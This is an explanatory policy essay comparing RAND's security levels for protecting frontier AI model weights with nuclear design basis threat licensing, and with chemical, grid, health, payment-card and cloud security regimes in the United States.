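# Legal and regulatory means of requiring AI developers to defend against defined classes of attacker

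## What it means to set security by attacker class

An AI model such as Claude or GPT is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Anyone with a copy of the file can run the model. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have been considering what frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, should have to do to prevent theft of these files. One option is to require them by law to withstand a particular kind of attacker, such as a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. Nuclear plant operators must already be able to defeat an attacker defined by their regulator, called the "design basis threat", and can lose their licence if they cannot. AI developers need no such licence, so a similar duty for them would have to rest on some other legal power.

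### Why model weights are worth stealing

Training a frontier model costs far more than running one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a finished model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Both models are long out of date, but the gap explains why someone would steal a model's weights, which contain the results of all the computing power, data and algorithmic improvements that went into training. To run the stolen model, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into), which RAND thinks an attacker might infer from the weights.

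A paying customer reaches the model through the developer's servers, where the developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close the account. The developer can do none of this when someone runs a stolen copy. How much harm follows depends on what the model can do. Anthropic, which makes Claude, writes in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that its most powerful models could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 analysis, adds the risk of faster cyberattacks.

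The same analysis argues that the most dangerous models probably never leave the company. Developers keep versions without safeguards for testing, and versions deliberately tuned to bring out hazardous abilities. Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), reported that Anthropic did not intend to release one internal model. A security duty that began only when a model went on sale would not cover these models.

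Theft of a model is also permanent. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Damages paid afterwards cannot undo a theft, so to be effective the law has to prevent it.

Weights are convenient to regulate in one respect. They run to terabytes, so copying them is slow and noticeable, and few employees need to read the whole file. Know-how is much harder to contain, even if a developer guards its weights perfectly. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it.

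### RAND's five security levels

Most of the vocabulary for this subject comes from the 2024 RAND report. It draws on interviews with 32 experts and lists 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-in. It sorts attackers into five classes by skill, money, staff, infrastructure and existing access, and scores how feasible each method is for each class. Each class has a matching security level. A defence against a method first appears at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use that method, and all higher levels include it.

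| Level | Attacker whom the defences should thwart | Controls that mark the level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs: hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login; access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks | Weights only on servers, never on staff devices; mandatory outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Staff reach the weights only through software that resists copying; an insider-threat programme |
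| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; confidential computing, which shields the weights even while a processor is using them |
| SL5 | The handful of top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network; protection equal to that for Top Secret material |

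The step from SL3 to SL4 is large. Eight of the 38 methods are probably out of reach for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for states, so a company can be very good at stopping criminals and have no defence against some methods an intelligence service would try. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. From SL4 upwards, it no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points, and it expects real losses of convenience and speed.

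RAND defines each level by the attacker, and the accompanying list of controls is an estimate of the minimum that would stop that attacker. RAND says the lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about fundamentals at the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 controls would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's priority operation. They also disagreed about how many people may have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most. A legislature that copied the SL4 list into a statute would therefore be taking one side in an unsettled technical dispute.

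RAND hedges its definitions. An SL4 system can "likely thwart most" standard operations of leading states, and for SL5 RAND requires only that the claim of protection be plausible. The hedging is honest, but it gives a court no definite threshold for deciding whether a developer has complied.

Attackers also improve. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026, concludes that AI "has collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. If that is right, a criminal gang in 2026 can do things that in 2024 RAND's experts thought only states could do, and a developer with every control on the 2024 list for SL3 may no longer be at SL3. RAND anticipated this problem, since its scores describe what was feasible at the time.

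### Three ways to write the rule

The most direct way for a legislature to protect model weights is to prescribe controls, such as encrypting the file, logging every access and requiring two people to approve a transfer. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compared US security regimes for nuclear plants, chemical sites, the electricity grid, health records and other sectors. It found that prescriptive rules are clearer and easier to enforce, and one security manager who worked under such rules preferred them for that reason. The usual complaint is that these rules lead to box-ticking, because a company that has put every listed control in place has complied even if someone then steals the weights.

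Alternatively, the law can require "reasonable" care and leave the measures to the developer. Such a rule stays relevant as technology changes and suits companies of different sizes, but it is hard to decide how much security is enough. RAND observes that under flexible frameworks different organisations reach "wildly different conceptions" of adequate security, which is more tolerable when a company mainly risks its own money than when the public bears the loss. Those who judge whether care was reasonable also tend to look at what similar companies do. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, gives two reasons to expect that common practice to be too weak: a developer suffers only a fraction of the harm from a stolen or sabotaged model, and it falls behind its rivals if it spends heavily on security and they do not. A court can find a whole industry's practice too lax, but normally only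 after something has gone wrong.

Mitch and colleagues give a fair account of the case against intervening at all. Developers already have commercial reasons to guard their property, along with money and expertise, and strict rules could shut out small firms or help competitors in China. This argument is strongest for attackers a company would want to stop anyway, but weak for intelligence services, because stopping them costs far more than most companies would choose to spend.

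The remaining approach is to specify which attacker the developer must be able to stop. The regulator describes the attacker's skill, budget, time and inside help, and the developer chooses the defenses. In Mitch and colleagues' terms, this is an outcome-based rule, because it sets a result and leaves the method open. Most outcome-based rules are vaguer. For example, one objective in US rules for chemical plants is to "deter theft", which doesn't specify what kind of thief the plant must deter.

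Only this third form resembles a design basis threat. The regulator sets the standard in advance and from outside the industry, so a developer cannot meet it by showing that it completed a checklist or was as careful as its competitors. Someone can also test compliance directly by playing the attacker and trying to take the weights. When real attackers get better, the regulator revises the description of the adversary, which raises every developer's obligation.

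A failed mock attack shows only that one team failed on one occasion, and convincingly imitating a leading intelligence service takes people and tools that few organisations have. A statute would also have to describe the adversary in more detail than a RAND security level does. RAND put syndicates and disgruntled employees together in SL3 because stopping either costs about the same, although the necessary measures only partly overlap.

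Real regimes usually mix these forms. Mitch and colleagues' sketch of a government-enforced scheme for AI combines prescribed controls with flexible ones and adds the goal of protecting against nation states. This mix seems sensible because a short list of controls gives inspectors somewhere to start, as long as completing the list does not count as proof that the attacker would fail.

### Where developers say they stand

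*Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that developers do not publish a RAND level for themselves. Anthropic comes closest, with a roadmap (version of 19 October 2026) that sets the goal of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The company hopes and expects that its present measures will achieve this, but adds that it cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. "Most attackers" is a proportion rather than a class, and the passage does not identify the remaining attackers.

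Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, recommends that the industry as a whole adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" at two points. The first is when a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. The second is when models could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, including research on AI itself. For the second point, the policy also sets the standard by attacker, recommending defences that would hold against the strongest plausible adversary not bound by an industry-wide safety regime. But Anthropic will not commit to SL4 unilaterally. It argues that if careful companies stop to build defences while others carry on, the least careful set the pace. This argument can be read as an excuse or as a case for legislation. Anthropic takes the second view,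 and thinks the best way to put its recommendations into effect would be through third parties with authority over all the relevant developers.

Anthropic's practical work is at an early stage. In May 2026 it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much such networks would reduce productivity, but it had not given much attention to the physical security to match. It planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". As part of a broader hardening programme, it aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027.

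*Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates, from the outside and without an audit, that frontier companies are generally at about SL3. Based on Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), it credits Anthropic with some SL4 measures, including allowlisting, which lets only approved programs run, and a cap on the rate at which data can leave. However, Anthropic enforces the cap in its network, while SL4 calls for hardware. The analysis is less informative about OpenAI, which has published less. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires extra safeguards during development for any model that reaches its "Critical" capability threshold, released or not, but is vague about what those safeguards are and when they would be in place. In 2025, Nevo noted that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

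Some evidence suggests that even SL3 protection is not assured. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used Anthropic models, including the powerful Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks. Nobody took any weights, so the episode does not show that the weights file was exposed. But the contractors were insiders of a sort, and the SL3 attacker class includes insiders. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's later disclosures, notes that offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all usage on sensitive computing clusters.

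SL4 is still some way off, but it consists largely of known engineering that companies have been slow to pay for. RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. A year later Nevo judged that no existing facility could make full use of frontier models and also defend them against a top state's priority operation, and estimated that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) provides a first version of a standard, but facilities that meet it would still have to be built. Nobody could yet comply with a law that required SL5 immediately. Requiring SL4 would hold every developer to roughly what Anthropic already recommends for all of them.

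### The four parts of a mandate

Naming an attacker in a statute is not enough to protect against it. Mitch and colleagues found that regimes work less well when institutional capacity, security requirements, verification or enforcement is weak. Their finding helps identify what goes wrong, but they had too little public data on security outcomes to say which design protects best.

For AI, it is useful to divide the problem slightly differently, into four parts. A mandate needs a requirement that says what the developer must protect and against whom. It needs someone other than the developer who is competent to verify that the defences would hold. That person needs access, meaning a right to see the designs, enter the buildings and attack the systems. Mitch and colleagues treat access as part of verification, but it is separate here because even a skilled assessor can establish very little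 from only what the developer chooses to publish. Finally, the mandate needs a sanction that costs the developer more than the security would.

Anthropic's voluntary policy shows how far a company can go without the last of these. It contains a requirement of sorts, though the roadmap goals are "not hard commitments". It provides for an outside reviewer to check about once a year whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether the defences work. In some circumstances, external reviewers also receive a nearly complete version of the company's risk report and may ask questions about it, but the policy gives them no right to test the security of the weights. If Anthropic misses a goal, the consequence is that it says so publicly.

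## How nuclear licensing enforces a defined attacker

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes it unlawful for a company to possess or run a nuclear reactor in the United States without a licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues the licences and repeats the ban in section 50.10 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* (2021). A plant's owner therefore has to satisfy the NRC that the security is good enough before the plant starts up, and the NRC can later change the licence's terms or withdraw it. A regulator without this power usually has to wait for a company to break a rule and then prove that it did.

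### Who the attacker is

*§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, an NRC rule in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR), sets out two design basis threats: radiological sabotage, which means damaging a plant so that it endangers the public with radiation, and theft of material that could go into a nuclear weapon. Power plants have to protect against sabotage. Two fuel factories, in Virginia and Tennessee, handle highly enriched uranium and have to prevent theft as well. The factories are the closer comparison for an AI developer, whose attacker also wants to steal something.

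The public text of 10 CFR 73.1 describes a violent assault by well-trained people who are willing to die and who may have automatic weapons, explosives and help from an insider. It also covers vehicle bombs and cyberattacks, but omits the number of attackers and their exact equipment. The NRC puts these details in restricted documents, open only to people who need them and have passed a background check. This gives operators a specific force to plan against without revealing to attackers how large a force they would need to win. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the NRC has chosen a realistic adversary.

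The NRC has had design basis threats in its rules since 1979 and reviews them regularly. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it raised them by sending orders directly to licence holders, and later wrote similar requirements into a general rule, *Design Basis Threat* (2007). The orders needed no new legislation because the NRC could change the terms of the recipients' licences.

### What the operator has to do

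A separate rule, 10 CFR 73.55, sets out what each power plant must do to defend against this attacker. According to the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal to loosen the rule, a plant must currently be able to detect, assess, intercept and neutralise attackers up to and including the design basis threat. The rule also prescribes many of the means, including at least ten armed responders, clear ground beside certain barriers, a minimum level of lighting and a review of the security programme every 24 months. Even the standard example of a rule defined by its attacker therefore combines a required outcome with prescribed measures.

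The plant operator identifies "target sets", each the smallest combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or expose the spent fuel. The defence succeeds if at least one item in every set survives, so guards do not have to save every pump and cable. Developers defending model weights have no such margin, because a thief needs only one complete copy.

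To guard against insiders, the rules require psychological assessments, criminal-record and credit checks, and continuing observation of behaviour for anyone allowed to move around the plant unescorted.

The operator writes its measures into a security plan, with companion plans for training, contingencies and cybersecurity, and submits them to the NRC for approval. Another rule, 10 CFR 50.54, makes the approved plan a condition of the licence and forbids the operator to weaken it without the NRC's consent. The operator is therefore legally bound to maintain the defences it planned against the defined attacker. An inspector can check whether guards were posted where the plan requires, which is far easier to prove than whether the plant would have defeated an attack.

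### What inspectors find

Some NRC inspectors work permanently at the plants and watch daily operations, while security specialists visit from regional offices. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* records 162 security inspections at power plants and fuel factories in 2025. They produced 64 findings, 62 of them in the lowest category of seriousness. The other two led to escalated enforcement, and the NRC does not publish the details.

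The number of findings fell by 48% from 2024, but this is not a reliable measure of better security because inspections also changed. The NRC attributes the fall to large reductions in several areas, including cybersecurity, and to its own move to a different style of inspection. In June 2025 it told inspectors to check only the minimum number of samples unless a plant was performing badly. A lapse in government funding then stopped routine inspections for six weeks in October and November.

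Cybersecurity accounted for 41 of the 61 findings at power plants. The NRC has inspected it under the regular programme only since 2022, and expects the number of findings to fall as operators gain experience. The agency also relies on outside contractors for some of the expertise. In April 2026 the commissioners asked staff to identify gaps in skills and training before bringing the contractors' work in-house. An AI regulator would start with cybersecurity, the harder part of the job, because most protections for model weights are digital.

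### Mock attacks

An approved plan might still fail, so the NRC tests plans with mock attacks. Congress made this a legal duty in 2005 by adding section 170D to the Atomic Energy Act. The section, as quoted in the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), requires security evaluations with force-on-force exercises at least once every three years. The exercises must simulate the design basis threat "to the maximum extent practicable", and the NRC must address conflicts of interest that could influence the results.

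Inspections in 2025 had two phases. Inspectors first walked the site, studied the guards' positions and tried out attacks on a model of the plant. They then wrote scenarios aimed at possible weaknesses, with advice from serving members of US Special Operations Command. In the second phase, a mock adversary force carried out these scenarios, using electronic equipment to simulate gunfire and explosives. At a power plant, the attackers tried to reach and "destroy" a complete target set. The plant needed two guard forces during the exercise, one to fight the mock attackers and another to keep protecting the reactor.

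The NRC held 18 of these inspections in 2025, 17 at power plants and one at a fuel factory. Bad weather and the funding lapse forced it to cancel three exercises, which left 33.

| Grade | What it means | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The site showed that it could carry out its approved protective strategy | 30 |
| Marginal | Guards prevented the loss of a complete target set, but the attackers "destroyed" part of one first | 1 |
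| Ineffective | The site did not show that it could carry out the strategy | 2 |
| Indeterminate | An anomaly, such as a breakdown in control of the exercise, made the outcome impossible to judge | 0 |

About 6% of the exercises were ineffective. From 2018 to 2025 the NRC recorded eight ineffective exercises, never more than two in a year. The high pass rate may mean that the guards are good or that the tests are manageable, and the published figures are not enough to tell which. The exercises include no attackers stronger than the design basis threat, so the figures also don't measure how well guards would defend against them.

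### What happens after a failure

Under the system in force in 2025, an ineffective exercise counted as a deficiency, and NRC inspectors had to grade its seriousness. Security findings at power plants run from green, for very low significance, through white and yellow to red. All eight ineffective exercises received a final grade of green. The operator had to correct the problem and take temporary measures where necessary, but a green finding brought no further action after that.

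This is milder than revoking the plant's licence, which many people assume happens when a plant loses a mock battle. There is a reasonable case for the milder approach. Exercises exist to find weaknesses before a real attacker does, and an operator that fears losing its licence has a strong reason to dispute the scenario and the score. NRC staff say that something like this happened even with mild consequences, and complain of a "win or lose" mindset.

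The NRC can impose stronger sanctions for worse failures, from a notice of violation or a fine to changing, suspending or revoking a licence or shutting a plant down. It can also issue orders when nobody has broken a rule, if public safety or national security requires them. In 1980 Congress set the maximum fine for a continuing violation at $100,000 a day, and inflation adjustments have since more than tripled it. A one-gigawatt reactor running at full power and selling electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour takes in almost $1 million a day. An operator therefore has much more to fear from a shutdown than from a fine, though the NRC seldom has to order a shutdown over security.

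### The attacker that operators need not stop

A 1967 rule makes an important exception. As reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 50.13 Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*, it does not require an applicant for a reactor licence to provide protection specifically against attacks by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". The rule grew out of a dispute over the Turkey Point plant in Florida, where an objector argued that the reactors should be able to withstand an attack from Cuba. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, considered defending the country against foreign enemies to be the job of the armed forces and security agencies, and a federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1968.

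The NRC has kept this position. Its 2026 rules for new types of reactor contain the same exclusion (CustomsMobile, *§ 53.110 Attacks and destructive acts*), and its June 2026 proposal describes the design basis threat as focused on non-state actors.

RAND's SL4 and SL5, by contrast, both assume an attacker backed by a state. Nuclear law is therefore a good precedent for requiring a private company to defeat terrorists, criminals and treacherous employees at its own expense, but a poor one for requiring it to defeat a foreign state. A legal duty to meet SL4 would require AI developers to defend against a stronger class of attacker than US nuclear power plant operators must.

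Whether the exception should carry over to AI is debatable. The 1967 reasoning works best for bombs and missiles, which an air force can intercept and a plant owner cannot. A thief may need only to transfer weights slowly and quietly out of a company's network, and usually only the company is in a position to notice. The rule's wording, "attacks and destructive acts", also does not obviously include espionage. On the other hand, a company can no more hold off an intelligence service alone than it can an air force, and RAND expected SL5 to need help from the national security community. A legislature that wants protection against states will have to decide which part of the defence the government provides, a question that nuclear law mostly does not address.

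### Is the test hard enough?

Critics object that operators know when the mock attack is coming, so they can rest their best guards and repair faulty equipment in time. A real attacker would choose a day when the site was less prepared. The NRC replies that a site needs notice to organise two guard forces and keep live weapons out of the exercise, and that the guards do not learn the scenario beforehand. The safety argument is persuasive, but the exercise still tests only how a site performs when prepared. The problem is smaller for computer systems, since testers can often attack a network without warning the staff who defend it.

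The choice of who plays the attackers has caused more trouble. When the NRC relaunched the exercises in 2004, the industry's trade association organised the mock adversary force and hired the security company Wackenhut to run it. Wackenhut also guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants, so it was supplying the attackers in tests of its own guards. The NRC defended the arrangement by saying that it set performance standards for the attackers and that its own staff designed and judged the exercises. Congress evidently saw a risk, because a year later it put a clause on conflicts of interest in section 170D.

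The most fundamental objection is that the industry may have influenced how the NRC defined the threat. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the NRC's revision of the design basis threat and found that some changes to the draft were made after the industry objected. It said the process created the appearance that the NRC had based the threat on what companies considered feasible to defend against. NRC officials said the changes came from further analysis of intelligence.

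The same issue came up again in 2026, when NRC staff planned to adopt an industry-developed scoring method that limits how many of the attacker's capabilities one exercise may combine. They wanted scenarios to be hard but still "reasonable for a private security force to defend against". Staff conceded that the method could create a perception that exercises do not test the full threat, but argued that it would make exercises more realistic and consistent. Some limit of this kind is probably unavoidable when the defender is a private company, but it risks tailoring the official attacker to what the industry can manage. An AI regulator would face even stronger pressure to do this, because no developer can yet meet SL5.

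### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, directing the NRC to rewrite its rules. On security, he directed it to reduce unnecessary burdens and respond to "credible risks". The NRC changed its inspection programme first. From January 2026 it cut NRC-run exercises from two to one per site in each three-year cycle, and added an inspection of one exercise run by the operator.

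The commissioners went further on 2 April, when the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) approved replacing eight of the eleven security inspection procedures with two new ones and inspecting cybersecurity every three years instead of every two. An operator may now write the attack scenario, but under the staff's design the NRC still picks the targets, the direction of attack and the attacker's capabilities, and must approve the scenario. Failing an exercise no longer counts as a deficiency in itself, although inspectors can still act on other problems they see. After the current cycle ends in 2028, the NRC is to stop running exercises and instead watch a single one that the operator conducts.

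The NRC argues that the changes make better use of operators' resources and keep its power of approval. Its staff had warned that operators might seem less accountable for fixing problems, that the quality of scenarios could vary, and that people might question the independence of a test the operator helps to design. The NRC is also dropping the label "ineffective", along with the formal outcomes in the annual report to Congress, so the figures for 2025 may be among the last of their kind. Section 170D says that the Commission "shall conduct" the evaluations, and it is unclear whether watching an operator's own exercise meets this legal requirement.

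The June 2026 proposal would keep the design basis threat but remove many of the prescribed security measures, including the minimum of ten armed responders. A plant could rely entirely on police or other outside armed responders if the Commission approved this beforehand. Tactical drills would fall from four a year to two, and each guard would have to take part in a full exercise once every three years instead of annually. Some new designs could be exempted from most of 10 CFR 73.55 if their owners showed that the defined attacker could not cause a large enough release of radiation. The NRC estimates that the industry would save between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate.

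The proposal would also change the aim from preventing serious core damage to keeping any radioactive release below a reference dose. Edwin Lyman, in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), objects that this would tolerate releases larger than the one at Three Mile Island in 1979. He is right, since the reference dose is 25 rem and the estimated maximum dose outside Three Mile Island was below 0.1 rem. Lyman also thinks that local police would arrive too late and lack the training. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says that the old rules reflect the threats and technologies of the past. The proposal says that existing reactors would meet the new aim by continuing to prevent core damage. Lyman himself welcomes its tighter protection for some fuels that terrorists could use in a weapon.

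According to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), the NRC planned, as of 1 September, to publish the final rule on 12 January 2027. That is about seven weeks after the executive order's deadline.

Supporters of outcome-based rules recommend dropping prescribed measures while still requiring defence against the defined attacker. But the effectiveness of such rules depends on how well the outcome is tested, and the NRC is relaxing the testing along with the prescribed measures. An AI regulator that let developers choose their own defences would need independent mock attacks more than a regulator that used a checklist would.

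### Which features need a licence

Much of this system could exist without a licence, but a statute or contract would have to make it legally binding, as the licence does now.

| Feature | Does it depend on the licence? |
|---|---|
| Approval of the security plan before operation starts | Yes. The company must need permission to begin. |
| Suspension, revocation and most shutdown orders | Yes. The regulator needs a permission that it can withdraw. |
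| Raising the standard quickly by order | Largely. The NRC can change the terms on which a plant runs; another regulator would need express power from Congress. |
| A binding security plan | Partly. A statute or contract can also bind a company to its plan. |
| Inspectors' right to enter and test | Partly. Licence holders must admit the NRC, but Congress can grant rights of entry without licensing an industry. |
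| A defined attacker, with some details secret | No. A statute, regulation or contract can define one, if the people who need the details can lawfully receive them. |
| Regular mock attacks | No. Congress could require them of any industry, given a right of access. |
| Grading and reports to Congress | No. |
| Fines | No. Many laws impose them on companies that hold no licence. |

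## What other US security regimes achieved without a nuclear-style licence

Most US companies that hold dangerous materials or sensitive data do not need a federal security licence to operate, so the government, or sometimes the industry itself, has to enforce security in other ways. Mitch and colleagues compared eight security regimes for RAND (they write seven but list eight). Besides nuclear power, the regimes cover chemical plants, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards, cloud services for federal agencies, and defence contractors, which have two sets of rules.

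The study also included 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025. The questions mainly covered what AI developers find difficult and how the government could help, so most of the evidence on the older regimes comes from audits and earlier reports. Few interviewees worked for an AI developer at the time, and some federal officials were reluctant to take part during the change of administration. Public data cannot show which regime gives the best security, so the cases are better evidence on whether companies followed the rules and, where they did not, why.

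### Chemical plants

Chemical plants are probably the closest comparison for AI developers, because a thief could use what the plants store to kill many people, and the public would suffer most of the harm. In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which required high-risk sites to meet 18 performance standards on matters such as theft, cybersecurity and access. Each company chose its own measures and wrote them into a security plan for DHS to review. DHS could fine a company that broke the rules or order it to stop operating, but sites did not need a DHS licence to open.

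*Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* (Murray, 2023) reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that ran the programme, screened more than 40,000 sites and classed 3,200 as high-risk. CISA carried out about 160 inspections a month, and more than a third found security gaps, which the company then had to add to its plan and fix. Murray was CISA's head of chemical security and was arguing for the programme's renewal, but the figures are still good evidence that a regulator needs to visit sites as well as read their plans.

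It is much less clear how much safer the plants became. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that DHS's new performance metric did not capture how much a site's vulnerability fell after the company carried out its planned security measures and inspectors verified them. DHS also relied on companies to report their own risks. Anderson (2019), testifying for GAO, cited an estimate that more than 2,700 sites had misreported the distance over which a toxic release could endanger people.

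GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020) found that DHS had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for more than ten years, although flexible standards are supposed to keep up with new threats. It also found that the programme did not adequately track or evaluate its inspectors' cybersecurity training. CISA then adopted a process for regularly reviewing the guidance. GAO closed its other five recommendations as no longer valid because the programme's legal authority had expired. A rule based on an attacker class would need revising far more often than once a decade.

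Congress had given the programme only temporary authority, which ran out in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 for a two-year extension, but Axios (2023) reported that Senator Rand Paul blocked its quick passage before the Senate left for the summer. Two months later the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), a business lobby, was still urging senators to pass the bill.

After the lapse, CISA could assess only sites that asked for help through ChemLock, a voluntary programme that Murray described as "in no way a replacement". GAO's *Chemical Security* (2026) found that CISA's chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years, and that the agency had cut back or ended services, including most on-site assessments. A federal budget summary quoted by the specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News (2026) also provided for ending ChemLock.

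The lapse also stopped checks of plant staff against the government's terrorist watchlist. CISA had been checking about 9,000 names a month and had found more than ten people with possible terrorist ties over the life of the scheme. Companies cannot search the watchlist themselves. In September 2026 GAO recommended that CISA offer voluntary checks, but DHS did not agree.

The chemical programme is evidence that Congress can create a strong security regulator without a licensing system. Its main weakness was the expiry date, which let one senator's objection end a programme that almost the whole House supported.

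### The electricity grid

The power industry relied on voluntary rules for decades. A blackout in 1965 cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States, and the industry responded by forming the organisation now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). NERC wrote reliability standards but could not enforce them, and some companies did not fully follow them. It asked Congress for stronger powers, but Congress acted only after a larger blackout in 2003. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 let NERC penalise companies that broke the standards.

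The electricity industry still drafts the grid's cybersecurity standards, and a federal regulator approves and enforces them. Industry drafting brings in people who know how the grid works, but it may make the standards more lenient. Mitch and colleagues cite a 2019 GAO review, which found that the standards did not fully cover the practices a leading standards body recommended.

Power companies had a stronger reason to cooperate than AI developers do, because one company's failure can black out its neighbours. Even so, their voluntary reliability scheme was not enough. An AI developer can carry on as before when a rival's weights are stolen, at least in the short term. Blackouts also put pressure on politicians because everyone notices them, whereas a spy may copy a model without the public noticing.

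### Health records

The US has a permanent law on health-data security, but too few people to enforce it. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) covers more than a million healthcare providers, insurers and related organisations, and an office in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces it. Mitch and colleagues report that the number of investigators fell by 30% from 2010 to 2023, and was only 60 at one point, while complaints and incidents rose substantially.

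In its early years the office relied mainly on organisations' own assessments of their security. When it began auditing a sample, it found widespread violations, and many organisations lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. The Defense Department also let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. Audits in 2019 found that some had not even set up multifactor login, and the department has since required outside assessments for many contracts.

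The health audits were very limited. According to HHS, the office audited 166 healthcare organisations and 41 of their business associates in 2016 and 2017, or roughly one in every 5,000 organisations under the law. Axios' *HHS enforcement of health data privacy is lacking* (2024) reported that the department's inspector general found the audits had checked only 8 of 180 requirements and that the office had done none since. Healthcare Dive reported that the inspector general concluded the audits were not effective at improving cybersecurity. The office blamed its small budget and the lack of extra money from Congress, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Watchdog finds gaps in HHS health data privacy audits* (2024).

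Reported breaches affecting more than 500 records rose by 102% between 2018 and 2023, according to *OIG Recommends Changes to HIPAA Audit Program to Strengthen Data Protections* (2024), a note by the law firm Brooks Pierce. The rise does not prove that weak enforcement caused the breaches, since criminals were also attacking hospitals more often.

An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to watch, so it could examine each one closely with a modest staff. But its inspectors would need rarer skills, and Congress could cut its budget just as easily.

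### Payment cards and cloud services

The payment-card industry wrote its own security standard, with 12 requirements for everyone who handles card data. Card networks and banks, rather than a federal regulator, enforce it through their contracts with merchants. The standard has more force than most voluntary schemes because a shop that can no longer take cards loses much of its trade.

Verification was the weak point. Outside firms scan merchants' systems for known flaws, and a merchant needs a clean scan to show compliance. Mitch and colleagues cite 2020 tests by Rahaman, Wang and Yao, which found that some scanners did not reliably detect known vulnerabilities. As a result, some merchants received certificates despite serious weaknesses. These certificates may have made matters worse by giving banks and customers unjustified confidence.

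Cloud companies need an authorisation under a programme called FedRAMP to serve federal agencies. The requirements depend on how much damage a breach would do, and a company that stops complying can lose its authorisation and its federal customers. The programme could not keep up with the number of companies applying, which led to delays, and some agencies bought services that had no authorisation.

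The agencies' behaviour is a warning for anyone who wants to use government purchasing to secure AI. A threat to stop buying works only if the buyer can do without the product, at least for a while, and an agency that badly wants the newest model has a reason to look for exceptions.

### RAND's four models for AI

Mitch and colleagues use these cases to sketch four ways of securing AI. The most demanding would need an act of Congress and would turn CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, into a regulator with its own inspectors. Developers would register their models and report how much computation they used in training, which would place them in one of three tiers.

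A developer in the top tier, which begins at 10²⁶ operations, would need an approved security plan and face regular audits and mock attacks by government teams. One suggested standard requires the developer to stop "sophisticated nation-state actors" from accessing, stealing or tampering with the weights. This comes close to a design basis threat, but it does not specify the attacker's budget, time or inside help.

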